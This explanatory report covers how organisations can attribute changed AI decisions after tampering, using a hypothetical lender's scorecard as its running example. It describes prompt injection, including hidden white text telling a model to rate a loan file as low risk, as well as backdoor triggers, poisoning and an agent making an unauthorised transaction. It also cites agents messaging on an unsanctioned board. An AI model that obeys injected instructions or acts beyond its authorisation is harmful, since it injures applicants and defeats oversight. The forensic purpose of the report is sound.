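# Attributing changed AI decisions after a compromise: whether organisations can show what changed and why

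## What an AI-driven decision is made of and how it can be compromised

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, an operation or a benefit. When someone tampers with such software, the organisation running it has to work out which decisions changed, which part of the system changed them, and whether the cause was an attack or an ordinary fault. This is hard because a refusal caused by tampering looks like any other refusal.

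A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to decide 10,000 loan applications a week, and the system normally approves 60% of them. At the start of week 20, someone alters one of the parameter files, which contain numbers the system uses to make its decisions. In the same week, a marketing campaign begins to bring in weaker applicants. The approval rate falls to 54%, and the lender's staff don't discover the alteration until the end of week 25.

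By then the system has decided 60,000 applications using the altered file. It has approved 32,400 of them, 3,600 fewer than it would have at the old rate. That shortfall is a net figure, so it reveals little about individuals. Which applicants would have got a different answer from the version the lender had authorised? How much of the shortfall comes from the file, and how much from the campaign? Who altered the file, and did they mean to do harm? Did the alteration affect anything besides loan decisions? Could the lender prove any of this to a refused applicant or a regulator?

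### The parts of a decision system

A decision system is everything that produces an automated decision: the input data, the model and its parameters, any prompts, retrieved documents and tools, the decision rules, and the software that runs them. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, uses "model" to mean something much narrower, a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. This definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, leaving banks to decide their own controls for both. A lender that protected only its models in this sense could fail to protect the rule that turns a score into an approval or a refusal.

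Credit scoring shows the parts at their simplest. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners whose text dates from 2007, describes the usual construction. The modeller takes a sample of past accounts, normally at least 1,000 good ones, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, and looks for characteristics that separate good from bad, such as payment history, current debts or time in the present job. Each possible answer earns a number of points, and the points add up to a score. If a higher score means a safer borrower, the lender grants credit at or above a cut-off and refuses it below. For an applicant with answers a₁ to aₙ,

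S = p₁(a₁) + p₂(a₂) + … + pₙ(aₙ), and the lender approves if S ≥ c.

The point tables p and the cut-off c are parameters, and an edit to each changes a different set of decisions. If someone raises c by 10, the system now refuses every applicant who scored from c up to just under c + 10, and all other decisions stay the same. If someone instead takes 10 points away from renters, only renters in that band go from approval to refusal. Either edit could lower the weekly approval rate, so the rate alone would not show which one someone had made.

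Inputs can change a decision without any change to the model. In an FDIC example, a bank does not report its customers' credit limits to the credit bureaus, the firms that compile borrowers' records. The bureau's scoring model may then use the customer's highest past balance in place of the missing limit. This makes the customer appear to be using more of the available credit, which lowers the score. Banks can also apply further rules after the score is calculated. Some send applicants whose scores fall within a certain range to a human reviewer. Others combine two scores, each with its own cut-off, and need a policy for applicants who pass one and fail the other.

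A language-model agent has more parts, and many of them change while it runs. An agent is software that takes actions of its own in pursuit of a goal someone has set. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined one called OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. Such an agent works in a loop. It takes in a message, adds it to the model's context (the text the model has in front of it) and to its memory, picks a next step, carries the step out through a tool such as a web browser, and feeds the result back into the context. Gruber and Hilgert sort the traces an agent leaves into five planes, and these also serve as a list of places where its decisions can change. Imagine an agent that handles loan applications:

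- Reasoning and cognition covers the language model's working towards an answer. A different model version may reach a different verdict on the same file.
- Identity and configuration covers the settings, standing instructions, credentials and permissions. One added sentence telling the agent to distrust self-employed income would shift a whole class of applicants.
- Knowledge and recall covers memory files, user profiles and searchable indexes that build up during use. The agent often writes these itself, so last month's cases can colour today's.
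- Communication and I/O covers the channels through which messages and files arrive. An applicant's uploaded payslip enters here, along with whatever else the applicant has put in it.
- Actions and effects covers tool calls, scheduled jobs and delegated tasks. If someone removes the step where a human approves a payment, a bad recommendation becomes a bad loan.

Ordinary software also surrounds the model. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the evidence that AI systems leave behind, lists input checks and prompt templates applied before the model runs, tools and memory access during the run, and output filters afterwards. An altered filter can reverse a correct decision by the model.

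### Kinds of compromise

A compromise occurs when an outsider or insider changes or controls any part of a decision system without authorisation. Compromises differ mainly in which part the attacker reaches.

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from to change what it does. The attacker needs to control only part of that data, under the definition in the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). If a fraud ring got into the lender's sample of past accounts and relabelled defaulters from one occupation as good payers, the next scorecard would give that occupation too many points.

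A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. In NIST's example, a square of white pixels makes an image classifier return whatever label the attacker wants. A credit model with a backdoor might approve every applicant who misspells their employer's name in one particular way and score everyone else normally. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people would notice. Such a backdoor could run for months at the lender without visibly changing the 60%.

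In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. NIST attributes the weakness to joining untrusted text to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. For example, an applicant could add white text to a white page of a bank statement, telling the model to rate the file as low risk. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the instructions come in through a document or web page that the system consults rather than being typed to the model by the attacker.

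An attacker can also corrupt the retrieval store, the collection of documents from which a system fetches material to give a language model. Organisations like retrieval because it lets them update the information a model uses without retraining it, but an intruder can change that information in the same way. Someone who edits the stored page on minimum income can change every decision for which the system fetches that page, simply by entering a plausible wrong figure, without hiding any instructions in the text.

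In model substitution, an attacker replaces the approved model with another. *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical hospital system that suddenly starts giving bad advice on surgery, causing several deaths. The first hypothesis is that someone replaced the whole model, and a download command in the system's logs might reveal this. An attacker can also replace the model at a vendor, before it reaches the organisation. Banks buy data, parameter values and complete models from vendors, as the Federal Reserve points out, and may never receive the underlying code.

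The last kind is the insider parameter change, in which someone with legitimate access edits a model's parameters without authority. The change to the lender's file may be an example. The FDIC wants controls that let only approved parties alter a model's code, and warns that improper alterations can be used to evade risk limits or hide losses. An insider with permission to write to the file can change the parameters without any knowledge of machine learning.

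Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list root causes for investigators to test: data poisoning, backdoor insertion, prompt injection, poisoning of the retrieval store, jailbreak (a user's attempt to get round the restrictions on a model's outputs), model drift, and supply-chain compromise or model substitution. They show why such a list is useful with an invented financial advice firm, whose AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product for several weeks and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted retrieval entry, a prompt injection, a model update, or weak authorisation on the transaction tool, and clients would see the same bad advice in each case.

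The list has no entry for the insider who edits a parameter file. NIST's nearest category is model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model's parameters, but NIST places it at the training stage and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. Neither the literature on AI attacks nor the literature on cybersecurity therefore fully covers the lender's problem, although editing the file is probably the easiest of all these attacks to carry out.

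Some harmful decisions do not result from an attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add a null hypothesis to their list, "benign but harmful" behaviour, in which a model that works faithfully still produces a harmful output. The Federal Reserve similarly notes that a bank's model can be sound and produce accurate outputs but still carry high risk if people misapply it. The FDIC specifically warns against using a scorecard built on borrowers with strong credit records to assess subprime applicants. In that case, every file would match the authorised version, but applicants would still get wrong answers.

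People also break systems by accident. For their surgery system, Edwards and colleagues list three innocent explanations alongside the malicious ones: a software library update, a data preparation fault introduced with new code, and new input features that made the model less accurate. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list has no separate entry for any of these, but anyone investigating the lender would have to rule them out.

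Drift is a change in a system's behaviour or accuracy over time that isn't caused by an attack, usually because the data or the world changed. The lender's campaign causes drift because weaker applicants would bring approvals down even if nobody had altered the file.

### Forensics for AI systems

Digital forensics sorts out such rival explanations for computers in general. Edwards and colleagues adopt the US standards institute's definition of it as the application of science to identifying, collecting, examining and analysing data while preserving its integrity and keeping a strict chain of custody (a record of who handled the evidence and how). The routine for a seized disk is well established. The examiner copies the disk, computes a hash of the copy (a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone changes the copy), stores the copy where nobody can overwrite it and logs every transfer.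 Another examiner who repeats the procedure should get the same result.

Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, proposed extending this to AI. They argued that research on AI safety had concentrated on preventing failures, but companies were deploying AI so fast that failures would happen anyway and someone would have to investigate them. They gave the first working definition of AI forensics: the scientific and legal tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence "pertaining to failures in AI-enabled systems". An investigator would ask questions close to the lender's, including what sequence of events led to the failure, where it took place, whether it was malicious, who is responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it.

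They divided the evidence by location into the training process and its data, the hardware and software that host the system, the application around the model, and the model itself. For example, a training set's modification history can help expose deliberate manipulation and the people behind it.

The term "AI forensics" has caused confusion because many writers also use it for investigators' use of AI, for instance to sort through seized files. Staeves and colleagues call that "AI for forensics" and keep "AI forensics" for investigations in which an AI system is involved in a crime. This fits older terms such as "memory forensics" and "network forensics", where the first word names what is being examined.

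Staeves and colleagues also object that the 2019 definition covers only failures, and so misses an AI system that worked properly as the instrument of a crime. This objection has some force for the lender too, because its software may have run without error after week 20, applying exactly the numbers in its file. To call that a failure, the lender has to compare it with the approved baseline, the version of the system it had authorised to run. Dehghantanha and Homayoun object instead that the 2019 scheme centres on the model and offers little on serving software, retrieval stores and agents' action records, which dominate present-day incidents.

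By their own account, the field covers only work done after an incident, with whatever access the investigator can get, and findings that can withstand challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. This is a stricter standard than debugging requires. An engineer who finds the altered file can restore the old one in minutes. But showing an applicant refused in week 22 whether the alteration caused the refusal requires evidence from week 22, which the lender has only if someone arranged beforehand to keep it.

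## What it means to attribute a changed decision

If one of the people the lender refused in week 22 asks what was responsible, the altered file, the employee who edited it, and the lender, which failed to notice, may each be a true answer. People use the word "attribution" for all three claims. Causal attribution shows which change in the system made a decision, or a group of decisions, come out differently. Actor attribution shows who made the change and whether they meant to. The third kind of claim is about who must answer for the result, which is largely a legal question.

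Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) argue that current practice confuses questions such as what caused a decision to change and who was responsible, although each has its own standard of evidence. They propose *HANSARD*, a design for keeping evidence about groups of AI agents, which has not yet been tested. Under this design, investigators would have to rerun events without the suspected cause to support a claim about cause. To name a responsible party, they would also need independent records from separate organisations that agree with each other.

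Settling one of these claims can leave the others open. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, gives the example of Bill, who works in human resources and finds that a spreadsheet has vanished from his computer. Network records show that his supervisor Susan's computer deleted it the evening before. That explains how the file disappeared, but Susan may have deleted it on purpose, someone may have tricked her into it, or an intruder may have used her machine. Lin distinguishes between the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible, and notes that finding one doesn't necessarily reveal the next.

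The lender could end up in the same position. Its staff might rerun the week's applications with the old file and learn exactly which refusals the edit caused, but not who made it, because the edit came through a password that six people share. Or an employee might confess to the edit after the lender had deleted the applications, so nobody could say whom it harmed. Responsibility can even be assigned before anyone knows who made a change or what it affected. Lin imagines a warship from the fictional state of Elbonia damaging an American one. The United States would hold Elbonia responsible from the start, and Elbonia would have to show that the captain had acted alone.

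Investigators can also sometimes infer intent without knowing who was responsible. Lin observes that they sometimes presume malice because the behaviour is so unlikely to have an innocent explanation. Unlike a misplaced decimal point, an edit that gave extra points to employees of one small company would look deliberate whoever had made it.

### The approved baseline

Suppose the altered version of a model gives decision A(x) for an applicant with inputs x, and the approved baseline gives B(x) for the same inputs. The alteration caused a change in that applicant's decision if A(x) and B(x) differ when everything else stays the same. A difference between the two model files doesn't prove this, because many applicants will get the same decision from both. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat a mismatch between a model's weights and a known good copy as an indicator rather than automatic proof of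 cause.

"Everything else" includes chance, because some systems give different answers to the same input from run to run. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented chain of four steps. One step retrieves information that largely determines the outcome, a later step acts on it, and the other two have no influence. When Mahale redraws the action of a step with no influence and lets every later step draw again, that step appears to shift the outcome by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as the retrieval step. When Mahale keeps the later random draws as they were, the step's apparent effect falls to zero. The lender's scorecard makes no random draws, so it doesn't have this problem.

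The baseline should be the version the lender had authorised, which may not be the one that ran in week 19. If an engineer had lowered the cut-off in week 18 without permission, using week 19 would mean measuring one unauthorised change against another. If the lender's credit committee had approved a stricter cut-off from week 23, some refusals after that date would have happened anyway, so the baseline would have to change partway through the incident. The lender can't settle either case from the files, because they contain numbers and no record of who agreed to them. It needs minutes, a signed approval or a change request to know which version it had authorised.

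When the lender attributes a refusal to the alteration, it claims only that the approved version would have accepted the application, not that accepting it would have been right.

Authorised changes also reverse individual decisions. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a loan that a lender grants before a routine model update and would deny after it. Models with similar average accuracy can disagree about particular people, so a difference between two versions is not evidence of an attack. The compromised lender's case differs from a routine update because nobody with authority had accepted the new version.

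### The same applicants under both versions

Suppose the lender kept all 10,000 applications from one of the affected weeks and runs them through both versions. The approved version accepts 57% and the altered one 54%. Since the applicants are the same, the marketing campaign can't explain this gap. The campaign is relevant to the remaining drop, from the usual 60% to 57%.

| | Altered version approves | Altered version refuses | Total |
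|---|---|---|---|
| Approved version approves | 5,200 | 500 | 5,700 |
| Approved version refuses | 200 | 4,100 | 4,300 |
| Total | 5,400 | 4,600 | 10,000 |

The alteration changed the decision for 700 people, turning 500 approvals into refusals and 200 refusals into approvals. The 3-point gap reflects only the net difference of 300. Of the 4,600 people the altered version refused, 500 (10.9%) were refused because of the alteration, and the other 4,100 would have been refused anyway. If the lender has the applications and both files, it can tell each of them which group they belong to. It can also identify the 200 borrowers whom the approved version would have refused. These borrowers are unlikely to complain, but the lender now carries the risk on their loans.

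The table shows decisions changing in both directions. Raising the cut-off can only turn approvals into refusals, so whether or not someone raised it, they must also have altered the points, for example by taking points from renters and giving extra ones to people who have held the same job for years.

Two-way changes like these also happen in real systems. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced the component that searches a document collection and sorted the queries into the same four boxes. On 648 financial questions, the old keyword method put at least one relevant passage in its top ten results for 306 questions, and one of the replacements did so for 462. The replacement succeeded on 184 questions where the old method had failed, and failed on 28 where the old method had succeeded. It therefore lost 9.2% of the old method's successes despite a net gain of 156 questions.

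Small edits can have the same effect to a lesser degree. When Irankhah and Arif changed one parameter of the keyword method from 1.5 to 1.2, the method lost 20 of its 1,600 successes on a collection of general-knowledge questions.

It would be convenient to predict which decisions had changed without running both versions. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether a model's confidence, or various measures of how far an updated open language model had moved from the old version, could identify questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Measures that compared the two versions' probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and code, but no measure was best on every type of task. Changes are easier to predict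 with a scorecard, since an edit worth a few points can only affect people near the cut-off. But the organisation still has to compare the two versions' results to find out which of those people's decisions changed.

### Without the inputs

Suppose the lender has the refusal rates but has deleted the applications. It can no longer fill in the four boxes, so it has to ask how likely it is that the alteration caused a given refusal. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both occurred. For the lender, it is the share of people refused by the altered version whom the approved version would have accepted. The table, which the lender can't see, gives 500/4,600, or 10.9%.

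Tian and Pearl work out the highest and lowest values that the rates allow. Let r₁ be the refusal rate under the altered version and r₀ the rate under the approved one. Then the probability of necessity, PN, satisfies

max(0, r₁ − r₀) / r₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀) / r₁.

With r₁ = 0.46 and r₀ = 0.43, the lower bound is (0.46 − 0.43)/0.46 = 6.5%, and the upper bound is 0.46/0.46 = 100%.

The range is wide because only the net change, a rise of 300 refusals, can be calculated from the rates. If the alteration also turned k refusals into approvals, it must have turned 300 + k approvals into refusals, and PN = (300 + k)/4,600. With k = 0, PN is 6.5%. With the true value, k = 200, it is 10.9%. At the other extreme, k = 4,300 and PN is 100%, because the altered version approves everyone the approved version would refuse, and all 4,600 of its refusals go to people the approved version would accept.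 That would be implausible for a scorecard, but it is consistent with the totals.

These bounds assume that exposure to the altered version was unrelated to applicants' characteristics, which Tian and Pearl call exogeneity, or no confounding. The assumption would hold if, for example, some applicants had been randomly routed to a server still running the approved file, where the refusal rate was 43%. It would not hold if the lender instead used its refusal rate from before week 20, which was 40%, as the comparison. The formula would then give a lower bound of (0.46 − 0.40)/0.46 = 13.0%, above the true figure of 10.9%, because the difference between the two rates would include refusals that resulted from the campaign's weaker applicants rather than the file.

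A further assumption, monotonicity, would reduce the range to a single figure. It assumes the alteration never helped anyone, so k = 0 and the lower bound is the exact answer. This is false for the lender, which had 200 reversals in the other direction. If the lender assumed monotonicity, it would report 6.5% and miss 200 people harmed. The files alone could prevent this mistake. If they showed that only the cut-off had risen, monotonicity would hold, and if they showed that the points had changed in both directions, the lender would know not to rely on it.

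Partial records narrow the range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter bounds from recorded characteristics of the people involved. Suppose the lender had recorded only whether each applicant rented, and that 4,000 did. Suppose also that the altered version refused 2,500 of these renters and the approved version would have refused 2,000, while among everyone else the altered version refused 2,100 and the approved version would have refused 2,300. At least 500 renters were then refused because of the alteration, which raises the overall lower bound from 6.5% to 10.9%. The upper bound falls to 89.1%, because the approved version would have accepted only 2,000 renters, so the alteration can account for at most 2,000 of the 2,500 renters' refusals. For any one refused renter, the range is 20% to 80%. Knowledge of how the system works can also help.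 *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds using incomplete information about which factors influence which.

Tian and Pearl also show that two sets of figures can together settle a question that neither can settle alone. In their invented lawsuit, a family claims that a drug killed Mr A. A randomised trial finds 16 deaths per 1,000 people with the drug and 14 per 1,000 without it, which makes the drug look almost harmless. Among people free to choose whether to take it, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. The trial implies that 1.4% of the whole population would die if nobody took the drug. The non-users who died already account for that entire 1.4%, or 28 people out of 2,000, so the users who died, including Mr A, would all have lived without the drug.

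The lender can put the same application through both files, whereas doctors can't give a patient both treatments from the same starting point. If it still has the files, the lender can run them on new applications and count the decisions that change in each direction. As long as the new applicants resemble the earlier ones, this gives a good estimate of the share of refusals that the alteration caused. For the person refused in week 22, it would give only a probability. The lender would need the inputs of that application to establish whether the alteration caused the refusal.

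### Without a baseline

An investigator may instead have the suspect system but no untampered copy of it. Schneider and Breitinger (2023) address this case in *Towards AI forensics*. Their main questions are whether an AI system caused an incident and, if so, why. They expect that the evidence will often be circumstantial, so they also ask smaller questions, such as whether the system behaves normally and whether it reacts more strongly than other models to things connected with the incident. They assume the investigator can watch values in memory while the system runs but can't read its source code. They call this grey-box access, though Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term for access to logs and configuration.

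In the first case study, a drone films football matches by following the referee. An attacker has trained the drone's vision system to also recognise one player's shirt number, so that the drone can drop on that player. The investigator feeds in match footage, groups the values in memory into 500 clusters and looks at the six images that activate each cluster most strongly. If all six show the same shirt number, the network has probably learned to detect it. On a measure of how consistently this pattern appeared, the tampered networks scored 5.0 in their top layers and the untampered ones scored 0.

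The result was less clear when the drone's legitimate job also required telling players apart by number. The tampered networks then scored 1.3 and the untampered ones 0.4. The difference was statistically significant, but an investigator with a single network would have needed an untampered one for comparison. Schneider and Breitinger accept that such a reference is not readily available and suggest the investigator may have to train one.

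The second case study is a parcel drone that an attacker has retrained to release its load over a particular person. Schneider and Breitinger simulated it with standard image collections and trained 30 networks of each type. In some simulations the attacker replaced the training images for the landing pad, and in others the attacker kept them and added new ones. Overall error was about 44% whether or not the network had been tampered with, so it could not be used to detect the attack. Error on the legitimate landing images rose from 40% to 99% when the attacker replaced them, which is easy to spot, but only to 42% when the attacker added images. To detect the added images, the investigator needed pictures related to the incident and a way to examine which internal features they activated.

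A third set of tests checked whether the investigator's own images covered everything the network had learned. The method was sensitive to its settings. For one network and image collection, it gave the right answer 92% of the time with one threshold and 13% with another.

These experiments used fairly inaccurate image classifiers, and the researchers knew which ones they had tampered with. The results support a claim about what a system has learned to do, which is weaker than the claim that this learning caused a particular crash. They also do not show who did the training. The lender is better placed if it has kept its approved file, because it can compare decisions directly instead of inferring tampering from traces inside the model.

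### Hard cases

Comparison with a baseline can mislead even when the evidence is complete. Suppose an applicant should score 610 and the cut-off is 600. The altered file takes off 15 points, and a separate fault takes off another 15 by losing the applicant's credit limit on the way from the credit bureau. The score is 580, so the system refuses the loan. If the lender repairs only one of the faults, the score rises to 595 and the system still refuses. Testing the faults one at a time would therefore suggest that neither changed the decision, although the applicant would have got the loan without either fault.

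The remedy is to test the faults together as well as separately. Sardianos and colleagues propose this for groups of agents, comparing the harm prevented by removing the whole group with the sum of the harm prevented by removing each member alone. Here, repairing both faults prevents the refusal but repairing either alone does not, so all of the harm is attributed to the combination. Sardianos and colleagues worry that attackers could exploit separate testing by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until no single one appears to matter. An insider who made two redundant edits could benefit in the same way.

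An investigator needs a different test when a backup fault would have produced the same decision. Suppose the altered file refuses someone, so the application never reaches a later check that is also faulty and would have refused them too. If the investigator restores only the file, the later check runs and the person is still refused. Sardianos and colleagues use a definition of cause by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which lets the investigator hold other events as they actually were. The later check didn't run, so the investigator keeps it inactive and restores the file. The person is no longer refused, so the file counts as the cause.

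Human reviewers also complicate the comparison. If the altered version recommends a refusal and a reviewer overrides it, the alteration has changed the recommendation but not the decision. The comparison is harder when both versions would send an applicant to a reviewer but with different scores. If the reviewer sees the lower score and refuses, it is unclear whether the score influenced the decision.

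Mahale separates a step's direct effect from its effect through later steps. To find the direct effect, the investigator keeps the reviewer's decision as it was, so the refusal stands and the file's direct effect is zero. To find the total effect, the investigator would need the reviewer to decide again with the correct score. The reviewer can't forget the first decision, so the lender could at best show the case to other reviewers, some with the correct score and some with the altered one. Comparing their decisions would show how much the score matters to reviewers in general, but it wouldn't prove what this reviewer would have done.

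Investigators may also disagree because they ask different questions. In Mahale's four-step chain, a rule for finding the point where the outcome became inevitable identified the step that acted, while a rule for finding the step whose own action made the biggest difference usually identified the retrieval. The two rules gave different answers in 52 of 60 runs, and Mahale considers both defensible, so investigators have to state which question their report answers. In the lender's case, one rule might identify the reviewer and the other the file.

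A measured effect of zero can also be misleading. On about one run in ten, the retrieval in Mahale's chain had a total effect of exactly zero because its direct and indirect effects cancelled out. Similarly, a low score could count against an applicant but also prompt the reviewer to look harder and find reasons to lend. Tian and Pearl themselves warn that the probability of necessity is too crude for causes that work through several stages.

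The definition works least well for decisions that feed later training data. Suppose the lender builds a new scorecard from accounts opened in weeks 20 to 25, approves it properly and puts it into use in week 40. The lender used the altered file to choose those accounts, so they include people the approved version would have refused and leave out others it would have accepted. An applicant refused in week 40 may therefore have been refused because of the original edit. But the new scorecard is now the approved baseline, so the comparison shows no change.

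To detect this, the lender would need the scorecard it would have built if nobody had altered the file. Tian and Pearl's bounds don't help because they assume the process producing the outcomes stays the same over time. The lender could retrain the scorecard without the accounts from those six weeks and see which decisions change. But it would still have no repayment records for the people it refused because of the altered file, since it never lent them money.

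## What has to be recorded about each decision

An organisation's record of a decision contains the inputs, the versions of all the components, the output and the action taken. The record for the applicant refused in week 22 must contain enough for the lender to rerun the application through both versions of the file.

### A record for the scorecard

A scorecard needs only a short record. Each item below is there because the lender couldn't answer some question without it.

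| What the lender records | What it can't answer otherwise |
|---|---|
| An identifier and the exact time | Did the system decide this application before or after the edit? |
| The data as the applicant and the credit bureau sent it | Did the lender's own software lose or change anything before scoring? |
| The data as the scorecard received it, including values filled in for missing ones | What would the approved version have decided on the same inputs? |
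| A hash of the parameter file in use, and the versions of the rules and software | Which version made this decision? |
| The points for each answer and the total score | Does a rerun reproduce the original result? |
| The cut-off and any later rules | Did the score cause the refusal, or did a later rule? |
| What a human reviewer saw and decided | Did the alteration change the decision or only the recommendation? |
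| The letter sent, the amount lent and the interest rate | What does the lender have to put right? |

The record includes the data both as the bureau supplied it and as the scorecard received it, because data lost between the two can change the decision. For example, the applicant who scored 580 instead of 610 was affected by both the altered file and a lost credit limit. If the lender kept only the data the scorecard received, a rerun would give 580 with the altered file and 595 with the approved one. Both are below the cut-off of 600, so the lender would wrongly conclude that the applicant would have been refused anyway. With the bureau's original data, the approved file gives 610, and the lender can see that the applicant should have got the loan.

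The stored score is a check on the rest of the record. If the lender had kept only the bureau's data, a rerun through the altered file would give 595 instead of the stored 580. The 15-point difference would show that something outside the record had affected the decision.

None of these items identifies who edited the file, so the lender also needs a log of every change to it and a separate account for each person with access. The log shows when the file changed and through which account, and the decision records show the first applicant affected by the change.

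### A record for an agent

An agent takes many steps, each depending on what came before, so its audit trail has to cover "an extended decision and action chain" rather than a single output, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If a lender's language-model agent refused an application, for example, the trail would have to cover the steps that led to the refusal.

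The lender would first need a record of everything the model was given at each step, including its standing instructions (the assembled context). Without that record, an investigator can't tell whether the model received an instruction hidden in a bank statement. The uploaded statement isn't enough to establish this, because the software that extracts its text may have dropped the hidden words or cut the document short.

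For each retrieved passage, the lender needs to record the text, the document's version and the time of retrieval. If it stores only the document's name and someone later corrects the minimum income figure, nobody can tell which figure the agent used. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, would also record which agent read the material and whether it entered that agent's memory. The lender also needs to record messages between agents. Goli cites an investigation of a security incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

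The record should also include the model's version, its settings and the random draws it made. Mahale wants the draws stored so that an investigator can distinguish a step that did nothing from one whose effects cancelled out.

The record of each tool call needs to include its arguments and results. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard on agent identity sets seven minimum audit fields, which include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that the lender's agent had made a payment but not who received it.

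The last group of fields covers identity, permissions and approval. Zhao shows why they matter with the example of an invented firm. The firm's agent may email a document only if a person has approved a grant, which is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent, the server that issues grants and the mail gateway each keep a log.

- For one email, all three logs agree, so the email followed the policy.
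- For another, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed the email in the chat window, but the server has no matching grant. The email broke the policy, although anyone reading only the agent's log would think a person had approved it.
- A third email has no grant number and no identifier linking it to the other logs, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao classes this case as undecidable, because a grant may have existed.
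- The gateway also shows a fourth email that the agent's log lacks. People can use the agent's account, so the firm can't tell whether the agent sent it.

The lender would therefore give each agent its own identity and, for each action, record the permissions in force at the time, who approved the action and exactly what they approved. Zhao notes that the record would still not show what the approver understood.

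### What disappears first

An organisation that didn't record these things in advance may be able to recover some of them afterwards, if it is quick. Investigators of ordinary computers follow an order of volatility, collecting first whatever will vanish soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose one for AI systems, from most to least volatile:

1. Accelerator memory holds the values a model computes on specialised chips as it runs. The system may overwrite them within a single request, and recovery usually requires instruments installed beforehand.
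2. The assembled context usually disappears with the request unless the serving software logs it.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit are recoverable only if someone is already capturing them.
4. Host memory holds the running state of the serving and agent software. Investigators can copy it in principle, but their tools don't yet interpret agent software well.
5. Serving logs hold requests, responses and routing decisions. They are usually easy to collect if they exist, which depends on whether anyone switched them on.
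6. The retrieval store changes as people add and remove documents, so a copy captures only one moment.
7. Agent traces and memory are the saved records of an agent's actions and the notes it keeps for later use.
8. Model weights and checkpoints (copies saved during training) are fairly stable.
9. Training data and lineage, the documented history of how the developer produced the model, are the most stable of all.

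The lender's parameter file belongs on the eighth level, but it is "stable" only in the sense that it doesn't vanish by itself. Unless someone copies the altered file first, an engineer who rushes to restore the approved version will overwrite the best evidence of what changed. The order of the levels is also open to argument. The list ranks agent memory as more durable than a store of lending policies, but an agent may rewrite its memory during every task while the policies stay the same for months.

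Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the victim to obtain. Short-lived evidence is lost unless someone has arranged to capture it. Durable evidence, such as weights and training data, often reveals the most about poisoning, but it usually stays with the company that developed the model. A firm that rents a model can therefore lack both kinds.

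In the example of the financial advice firm, the model's provider traces the bad advice to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can show only that the suspect retrieval entry doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured. An outside regulator can show that the harm is systematic but not what caused it, and learns that the provider has since updated the model. The provider therefore holds the best evidence about a fault for which it may be liable. The lender avoids this problem because it has its own scorecard, but it would face the same problem if it had bought the scorecard from a vendor that kept the point tables secret.

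### Making a log tamper-evident

Someone who can edit the lender's parameter file may also be able to edit its logs. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect if entries are later altered or deleted, though it doesn't prevent such changes.

The simplest kind is a hash chain. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, h is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then

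Hᵢ = h(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

If someone changes entry 500, its hash changes and so does every hash after it. An insider who controls the log could recalculate them all, so the lender has to give the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor, at regular intervals. If the auditor received a hash on Friday, rewriting anything logged before then will produce a mismatch with the auditor's copy.

Hash chains are slow to check because the checker has to work through every intermediate link. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that a chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that one event was in a log of 80 million. Their prototype, which arranged the hashes as a Merkle tree, needed 3 KB.

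Suppose a log has four decisions, A to D. The lender hashes each one, then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result to get h(AB). It does the same for C and D to get h(CD). It then joins h(AB) and h(CD) and hashes the result to get the root, which depends on all four decisions. The lender gives this root to its auditor.

To prove that C is in the log, the lender supplies C, the hash of D, and h(AB). The checker hashes C, combines it with the hash of D to get h(CD), combines that with h(AB), and compares the result with the auditor's root. This is an inclusion proof, which Crosby and Wallach call a membership proof. The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold.

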